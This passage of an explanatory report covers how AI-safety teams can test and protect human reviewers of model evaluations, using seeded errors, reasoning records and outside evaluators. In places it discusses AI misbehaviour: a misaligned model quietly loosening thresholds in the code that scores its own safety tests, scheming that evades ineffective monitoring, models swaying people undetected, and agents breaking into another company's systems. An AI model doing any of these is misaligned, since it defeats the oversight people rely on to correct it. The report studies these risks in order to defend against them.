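A complete log of a reviewer's AI sessions includes their mistakes, basic questions and tentative doubts about colleagues' work. If a product manager can read it, reviewers will ask fewer questions or move to a private chatbot, so stricter monitoring will make the record worse. Mitchell and colleagues raised the same concern about measuring reviewers' behaviour.

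Jeff Layton, who proposed removing the kernel's tag in July, asked what anyone intended to do with the information. An oversight team should be able to say how it will use each field it records, and drop any field it can't justify this way. Keystrokes, screen recordings and the time spent on each page should be dropped, since none of them shows whether a person reasoned well. The remaining fields need different limits.

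| Material | Who can read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements, evidence, reasons for changes, model versions and session numbers | The oversight team, the people who decide on deployment, and auditors | As long as the company uses the model, and for some years afterwards |
| Text of AI sessions | The person who held the session and the coordinator; anyone else only for a named investigation | 90 days, or as long as the judgement if the claim is disputed or could change the decision to deploy |
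| Interview notes | The interviewer and the reviewer; the team learns only whether the claim needs another review | Until the team has settled the claim |

These periods are starting points, and legal duties to keep logs may override them. If a fault surfaces after 90 days in a claim that nobody thought important, the team will already have deleted the session text. It will still know which model and session produced the claim, but not what the analyst asked.

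Reviewers can also easily game the record once managers attach targets to it. If managers count how often reviewers change their minds after an AI critique, and treat a low number as a sign of independence, reviewers will defend first judgements they should have dropped. In the worked entry, that would have meant ignoring the server log. If managers count objections instead, reviewers will add trivial ones, or lock a vague first judgement that fits any outcome.

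Managers should therefore keep these figures out of pay and promotion decisions. The coordinator can still look for patterns across the whole team, such as a rise in the share of changes that cite only an AI comment as evidence. The system should also log each time someone opens the text of a session, and let reviewers see who has read theirs.

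## Testing whether reviewers still find errors

A team can keep complete records, run every critique without AI and rotate its reviewers on schedule, and still approve the faulty pass rate. None of these safeguards shows that a reviewer would notice that the rule about timed-out runs is wrong.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* for reviews in which a person is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager weighs up one candidate's application properly and rejects another with a click because an automated system gave it a low score, although both files would name a human decision-maker.

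Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to replace such claims with "explicit tests of reviewing power", which check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. One of their indicators is the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. Their paper is a perspective piece without original data, so it supports testing in general but not any particular test.

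### Planting an error and taking it out again

The team's own past mistakes are the best source of realistic faults. A good set covers all the kinds of fault that matter in a safety report:

- a script that drops crashed runs from the total (calculation)
- a sentence that cites a test of file access as evidence about network access (evidence)
- a summary that gives the average result and leaves out the worst task (framing)
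- a test with a shorter time limit than customers will have (purpose).

A colleague who did not write the fault should confirm that it is one, and that the reviewer's folder contains the evidence needed to find it. People should write at least some of the faults, because an AI may mostly write faults that AI tools also find. The faults should also not be too hard to find. If only one reviewer in 79 finds a flaw, as happened in the conference experiment with GPT-4, the score can hardly fall any further when reviewers get worse.

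The coordinator plants the fault in a review copy, keeps the clean master separately and records each change on a list that reviewers cannot open. Some copies should contain several faults and some none, because a reviewer who expects exactly one will stop looking after finding it.

The coordinator also decides in advance what counts as a hit. "Check the script" is too vague, while "the script leaves crashed runs out of the total" is a hit. A reviewer who flags everything would catch every planted fault, so scoring has to include false alarms on passages known to be clean. If H is the share of planted faults the reviewer flags and F the share of clean passages, a standard measure of how well the reviewer tells them apart is:

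d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with H = 70% and F = 10% scores 1.81. Another with H = 90% and F = 50% finds more faults but scores only 1.28. Someone must check each unexpected flag before counting it as a false alarm, because the reviewer may have found a real fault.

After the reviewer submits the critique, the coordinator reveals the planted faults and the reviewer rechecks those passages in the clean version. If the team ran the evaluation aid on the seeded copy, it should discard the aid's comments and run it again on the master. Before release, a second person compares the final report with the master and signs off every item on the list, including the faults nobody found.

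Staff should know that the team plants errors, roughly how often, and who sees the scores. They should not know when or where.

### What airports have learned from false threats

Airport security has used this method for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

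Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport, who knew the system was monitoring them. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. When a screener's hit rate on fake threats was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high. Earlier researchers had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this larger study strengthens the evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items.

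Screeners still did better on the fake threats than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. Some fakes are probably too easy. Buser and colleagues report that screeners at another airport judged about a third of the images to look unrealistic. An oversight team should likewise use its seeded-error score to compare reviewers or periods, not to estimate how many real faults it catches.

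Scoring individual screeners reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and that took between 159 and 324 fake threats per screener, depending on the period. More were needed when average hit rates passed 90%, because most screeners then scored close to the maximum. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had also recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats.

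The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport data well, gives the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a test with 100 planted faults has a reliability of 0.7, a test with 20 faults (k = 0.2) has a reliability of 0.32, and about two thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores is chance. Reviewers may differ from each other more than screeners do, which would raise the reliability, but a team should not rank people using a test with only 20 faults.

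The airport could not measure false alarms because its system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for reasons such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues also warn against dropping covert tests, because these cover manual searches as well as X-ray images, and because a screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume that it is safe. An oversight team's nearest equivalent to a covert test is an occasional mock report that an outsider builds around a flawed argument and submits through the normal process.

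### What the UK regulator advises

The ICO's advice concerns AI decisions about people, such as loans or job applications, so it applies to a safety report only by analogy. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, makes the most direct suggestion. It lists "mystery shopping" as an option organisations could consider, in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. The page does not explain the procedure further, but it seems meant to test whether reviewers hold to a justified objection. In the safety report, the coordinator could tell a reviewer who objects to the time-outs that a server fault caused all of them, and see whether the reviewer checks the log. Unlike a seeded error, which tests detection, this exercise tests whether reviewers resist pressure.

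The regulator's more formal guidance is less useful on testing. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March, requires active human involvement in every decision and does not accept ad hoc spot checks as a substitute. Reviewers need authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limits, but the draft does not explain how to test whether they can spot the system's errors. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described in November as still to come.

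### How many planted errors a team needs

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. Their hit rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the team could plausibly be missing anywhere from about an eighth to about half of all errors.

Detecting a decline takes more data. To compare two periods with true hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each is approximately:

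n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80.

| Fall in hit rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |
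| 80% to 40% | about 20 |

A team of eight that receives two reports a week and plants one fault in each would take 40 weeks to reach 80 faults. Comparing two such periods would take about a year and a half, and by then the team would probably have changed its tools and some of its staff.

Small teams can collect data faster with batches of short exercises. If each of the eight reviewers examines a different set of ten faults, the team has 80 results within a few days. Giving everyone the same ten faults would also produce 80 results, but one unusually hard fault would then count eight times. Reviewers know that a batch is a test and will probably concentrate harder than usual, so the team should still plant a few faults in live work. It should pool the results from those faults across reviewers, although they will be enough to detect only a collapse in performance, not a gradual decline.

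Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults and also find seven real ones, and real faults are equally easy to find, the report originally had about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real faults, so about three remain. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone (46% to 88%) means the number remaining could be anywhere from one to eight. If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, as they seem to be at airports, more will remain.

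### Errors that the AI misses

A team should measure reviewers' hit rates without AI, with AI, and on faults that the AI misses. To find the faults that the AI misses, the team runs the AI evaluation aid several times on each planted fault and identifies those the aid never reports. Half of the reviewers then examine the faults with the aid's comments on screen and half without, and they swap conditions for the next set. No reviewer sees the same fault twice.

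The figures below are invented, but they show why the overall hit rate can mislead.

| | 40 faults the aid finds | 20 faults the aid misses | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without AI | 24 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 36 (60%) |
| Reviewers with AI | 38 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 42 (70%) |

On the faults that the aid misses, reviewers with AI find a third as many as reviewers without it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Radiologists showed the same pattern when an AI overlooked a cancer. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss this effect and conclude that AI improves the reviews.

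The share of these missed faults that reviewers find is the most direct measure of their independent judgement, because a reviewer who only repeats the AI aid's findings will find none of them. The team has to compare the two groups on the same faults, since those the aid misses may be hard for people to find too. It should also rebuild the set of faults whenever it changes the aid.

### Why override rates and review times are ambiguous

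Many organisations already log how often reviewers overrule an AI and how long they take. These figures are cheaper to collect than seeded errors but much harder to interpret. If a share e of the AI's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong ones and f of the right ones, the override rate is:

e·h + (1 − e)·f

With f at 2%, two very different changes produce almost the same drop.

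| | Outputs that are wrong (e) | Wrong outputs overridden (h) | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 80% | 9.8% | 2% |
| This year, with a better model | 5% | 80% | 5.9% | 1% |
| This year, with a weaker reviewer | 10% | 40% | 5.8% | 6% |

A team cannot tell from the override rate whether it has the better model or the weaker reviewer, although the weaker reviewer lets through six times as many errors. The team can find out by seeding errors, because this lets it estimate h directly.

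The ICO warns in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that decisions may legally count as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. It adds in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that frequent changes to challenged decisions may point to a fault in the AI. Either pattern is a reason to read a sample of the cases.

Review times are just as ambiguous, because a reviewer may get faster through practice, better-organised logs, easier cases or skimming. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating shorter reviews with steady approval rates as a warning sign, but any of these could cause that pattern. Timing is most useful at the extreme. Nobody can read 60 transcripts in ten minutes, so a reviewer who approves 60 in that time can't have read them all.

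### How testing can do harm

The worst outcome is that a planted fault influences a real decision. Removing it from the report may not be enough if a manager has already copied the wrong pass rate into a presentation. The team should keep copies with planted faults away from everyone who decides on deployment, and no one should act on a review until the coordinator has revealed the faults. When a decision is urgent, the team should run the test on old reports instead.

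Testing can also change how people respond to real faults. A reviewer who finds runs in which the new model evaded a restriction might assume that someone planted them and wait for the coordinator to say so. Reviewers should treat every finding as real until the coordinator confirms that it was planted. A planted mistake in an analyst's script can also make the analyst look careless, so the coordinator should tell everyone who saw the mistake that the analyst didn't make it.

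Reviewers may resent the practice if they think managers use it to catch them out. They have good reason to object if a low score on a handful of faults can affect their pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but an oversight team will rarely have enough data to do this fairly.

People can also learn to recognise the test items. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. A team that keeps planting faults about time-outs will train reviewers to look for time-outs. Teams should retire each fault after use and regularly add new kinds.

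### What a failed test should trigger

A team should set its pass mark before testing. If reviewers fail when they find five or fewer of ten planted faults, someone whose true hit rate is 80% will fail about 3% of the time, and someone at 50% will fail 62% of the time. In a team of eight reviewers who are all at 80%, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails. The team should therefore retest anyone who fails once, using new faults, before judging them.

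If the first reviewer approved a claim in live work that involves the kind of fault they missed and could change a deployment decision, another reviewer should recheck it immediately, without waiting for the second test. The team then looks at where the misses occurred.

| Pattern across both tests | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low with and without AI | Lost or missing skill | Practice without AI, then a new test before the reviewer checks that kind of claim alone |
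| Good without AI, low on faults the AI misses when its comments are on screen | Automation bias | The reviewer completes an AI-off critique before opening the AI's comments |
| Good in batches, low in live work | Too little time, or low expectation of faults | Fewer claims per reviewer and more planted faults in live work |
| Most of the team low on one kind of fault | A gap in the team's expertise | An outside reviewer for that kind of claim |

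Similarly, aviation screeners who fall below a set score often have to complete extra training and recertify before they return to screening. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual review, for when reviewers find a serious problem with the AI. A team needs a similar plan for problems with its reviewers.

If most reviewers miss planted faults in analysis scripts, the company should hold any deployment that depends on a pass rate until someone who has passed the test has checked the script. If the company goes ahead anyway, the people approving the deployment should first see the hit rate, its interval and the list of faults the team missed.

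## What AI developers and regulators require

A company is mostly free to decide whether to measure its reviewers' hit rate, but it can't show that rate to the people who approve a deployment unless it does. Developers have begun to publish how they use their own models in safety work, and one has let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law has much more detailed rules for people who oversee AI products in use than for people who decide whether a new model is ready.

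### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, so the real gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller. The quantity still matters for review, because if reviewers have no more hours than before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck.

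Part of Anthropic's answer is an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain. However, Anthropic describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world, which suggests that the test mainly measured how well Claude reviews code written by people. Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer mostly checks Claude's own work, and it could catch a smaller share of bugs if it makes the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it.

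Some of the evidence on how well Claude works also comes from Claude. Anthropic reports that its coding agent succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, but a Claude judge decided what counted as success. In another study, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a work session in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026. A separate Claude that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases.

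Anthropic checked this judge for bias by repeating the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move. The judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour Claude. The check can't rule out shared blind spots, because the judge and the model may both rate the same wrong step highly.

AI has also started to do research on oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules,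 and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Some staff describe how this affects their own grasp of the work. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company selected these remarks, and they don't measure lost skill, but the experiences they describe resemble the slow loss that Bainbridge expected in plant operators.

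Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that Google has reported using AI assistance in almost all work that involves writing code, and that OpenAI has described it as part of daily research and development. It also says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is not aware of any company that strictly requires people to oversee its AI agents, though companies may have rules that METR has not seen.

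### When a model debugs its own tests

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures it. It also warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

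Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. Some of the tests ran on software that the model had helped to debug, which makes this finding less reassuring. The finding still has some value because Anthropic also used outside testers and methods that examine a model's internal workings.

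But a model can spoil a test without having hidden goals. If the new model had debugged the script for the safety report, it could have made the same unintended mistake about time-outs as the drafting aid. Anthropic's reassurance covers only the risk from a misaligned model, and unintended errors are probably more common than deliberate ones. A person who checks the raw logs could catch either kind.

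According to the same card, three Anthropic teams test the model for dangerous capabilities and write a report, which a fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviews and critiques. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's safety policy, receive the report and the critique and decide which level of safeguards the model needs. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar separation of critique from verdict for peer review. The card's account of the process does not specify whether the fourth team uses AI, or whether its members form a view before they read the report.

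Human judgement matters more as models become too capable for existing tests to measure. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored so highly on the relevant benchmarks that the company could no longer use them to determine whether the model was below the threshold. It therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon afterwards.

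People who use a model every day know it well, but its output also influences them. A company that runs such a survey could use pre-commitment in it too.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew partly on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be low, but the review shows that an outside reader can reject an argument that a company was ready to publish.

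For a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, which examines how far the model pursues the goals its developer intended. AllThings.How reports that Mythos Preview raised three concerns: staff had prepared the assessment under time pressure, some questions about the model's ability to recognise tests remained open, and there was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed.

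Using a different model from the same developer removes only some shared errors. Mythos Preview could also read relevant internal discussions, so it may partly have repeated doubts that staff had already raised. Its comments were about the amount of evidence and how quickly people had gathered it, so they give little indication of whether it would have noticed a wrong line in an evaluation script.

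### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm through scheming only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled people and understood its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these conditions.

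Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe their external review of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. To avoid groupthink, they first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of these problems.

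At the end, the team went back to the notes and found several significant points that the structured review had not developed, including that a model might be partly capable of scheming and that a model needs no stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. Committing to a written first judgement can therefore preserve doubts that a more systematic process later loses, as well as protect against AI influence.

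Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers also decide for themselves which parts of a case are weakest, and ideally how much risk remains, before they read the developer's view. They did not compare their method with one in which reviewers read the developer's view first.

DeepMind had used 11 tests of whether the model understood its situation, but the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Nine of the 11 checked whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task.

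#### Circular dependence

DeepMind assumed in its argument that people would oversee AI at least as well as companies oversee their employees. Barrett and colleagues object that ordinary oversight has failed even when no one was acting in secret. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

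They also warn that if AI helps write the monitoring, testing and logging software that later oversees AI, that software is no longer an independent safeguard. They describe two ways this could go wrong.

A misaligned model could deliberately make small changes to safety software, such as loosening a threshold in the code that scores a test. Engineers who trust AI-written code might approve the change, and months later a more capable model would face an easier test. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, but increasing.

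In the other route, which requires no bad intent, staff give a model more freedom as it proves reliable, check it less, and gradually stop understanding the work well enough to notice a failure. The reviewers considered this highly plausible if oversight is not robust.

The team worked out both scenarios from published material. It had little contact with DeepMind and does not report that either has happened. The second has better support from other research, since it combines automation bias with deskilling. The remedies differ. Regular practice without AI would help staff keep their understanding of the work, but people who understand the software could still miss a deliberate change if they don't read it closely. For code that scores safety tests, a company could require someone to read every changed line without AI.

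In DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of cases, according to Barrett and colleagues. Yet the safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could approve it or how quickly anyone could step in. The reviewers add that other safety-critical industries require proof that safety staff are competent, and that no comparable framework exists for people who evaluate AI. Seeded errors would be one way to provide such proof.

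The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than its writers intended.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside reviewer has no product to release, so they can be independent of the developer's commercial interests, but they still depend on the developer for evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, it relied partly on that report and the model's system card. It also used outside research, its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and early results from tests METR had not released. Independent evidence can help a reviewer find faults that a developer's documents don't reveal.

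METR then tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. The report states that, except where noted, the companies had not made METR remove anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers of a redacted review can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed its conclusions.

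Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during an evaluation. Those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators cannot assess these by testing the model alone. The point about timing holds even though Apollo Research is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the outcome.

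In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

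METR is so far the only organisation at the highest of three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (for example SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit) | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
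| Highest (METR) | Close to an employee's | Without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions in narrow categories such as customer data |

METR may also describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

An outsider with this kind of access and enough time could have found the fault in the safety report by reading the run logs.

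Time may be the main constraint. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their effort keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. He works for a vendor and offers no data. A small team can respond to the constraint by choosing a few claims and tracing each back to the raw evidence.

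Evaluators who work inside a company can also grow too close to its staff, a problem the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to solve by limiting how long its resident inspectors stay at one site. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which helps the evaluators learn the systems but could make them more reluctant to criticise. METR could rotate its evaluators in overlapping terms, so that the team always includes both newcomers and people who know the systems.

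#### Which AI the evaluators use

According to Anthropic, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address conflicts of interest, but an evaluator with no financial ties can still depend on the developer's AI. METR's staff have received internal tools from a company where Claude writes most of the code and reviews all of it. If they use Claude to search documents or summarise logs, Claude will influence which evidence they see about it.

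They may still need AI because there is so much to read. They could use another developer's model for the first search where confidentiality allows, or run it on Anthropic's machines if anyone can download it. For the few claims that matter most, they could read the evidence without AI. This would take longer, but they would be in a better position to disagree with Anthropic's own reviewers.

Evaluators should also publish which model they used for each task. The review of DeepMind's safety case states that any use of generative AI followed ethical guidelines and that the authors vetted the work for accuracy, but it names no tool or task. A reader therefore can't tell whether a Gemini model helped to review an argument about Gemini.

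### What the law demands

External evaluation is currently mostly voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Gaube and colleagues describe the article's purpose as reducing risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stop them.

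The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. A developer might try to satisfy this requirement with a warning in the manual, without asking anyone to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

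Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. It does not require organisations to test whether these people find errors. A hospital could therefore appoint a qualified radiologist, document the training and never learn that the radiologist misses most of the cancers that the AI misses.

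Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs help people trace what a system did. They do not have to show who formed a judgement first or what AI help that person had, so they cannot replace a reasoning record.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The log must also identify who checked it. This is the closest these articles come to requiring an independent second reader, but both people start from the AI's proposed match, so it can influence them both.

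None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, they will not normally cover the team that reviews the safety report, because Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the article mainly addresses real-time oversight, such as correcting a single output, rather than systemic oversight, in which people watch for patterns and change or retrain the system. Article 55 is more relevant to an AI developer. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. It lets companies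 decide which tools their reviewers use and whether anyone reviews without AI.

#### Rules from banking and auditing

In 2011, US bank supervisors came closer to describing a good oversight team in their guidance on the models banks use to value assets or estimate risk. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get changes made. The guidance said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For the safety report, that would mean reviewers who gain nothing from an early release, can read the analysis script, and can delay deployment.

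The supervisors wrote this long before reviewers had AI assistants. A reviewer could meet all three conditions and still take every objection from the evaluation aid. An AI developer that adopts the idea should also require the challenge to come from the reviewer's own examination of the evidence.

Since 2002, US law has required the lead partner and the reviewing partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after at most five years in a row. The evidence on whether such limits improve audits is mixed, so AI developers have no strong reason to adopt the same five-year limit. But the law shows that a regulator can enforce rotation by checking names and dates. AI-free review is harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to establish what a reviewer had seen and when.

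#### How the safeguards compare

The table compares the EU's rules for high-risk systems with what Anthropic has published. "Not found" means that a safeguard was not found in either the company's account of the release decision for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic may use safeguards that it does not describe there.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
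|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | Reported in part: a different Anthropic model reviewed a draft for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own tests | Not required |
| Separate people | Reported: an internal team critiques the capability report (February 2026), and METR has access (October 2026) | Required for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Pre-commitment or AI-off critique | Not found | Not required |
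| AI-off practice | Not found | Not required, though overseers need competence and training |
| Rotation | Not found | Not required |
| Reasoning record | Reported in part: Anthropic tracks how much merged code Claude wrote, with some gaps (June 2026) | Required in part: logs of the system's events |
| Tests of reviewers | Reported for the AI code reviewer (June 2026), not found for people | Not required |

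Anthropic tested its AI code reviewer on bugs from past incidents. The company could test its engineers on the same bugs, with and without showing them Claude's comments.

A developer could report such results in a system card without revealing anything sensitive. One page would be enough to name the models that wrote and checked the evaluation software, list the claims that a person examined without AI, and give the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Outside evaluators could check that page against the company's internal records.
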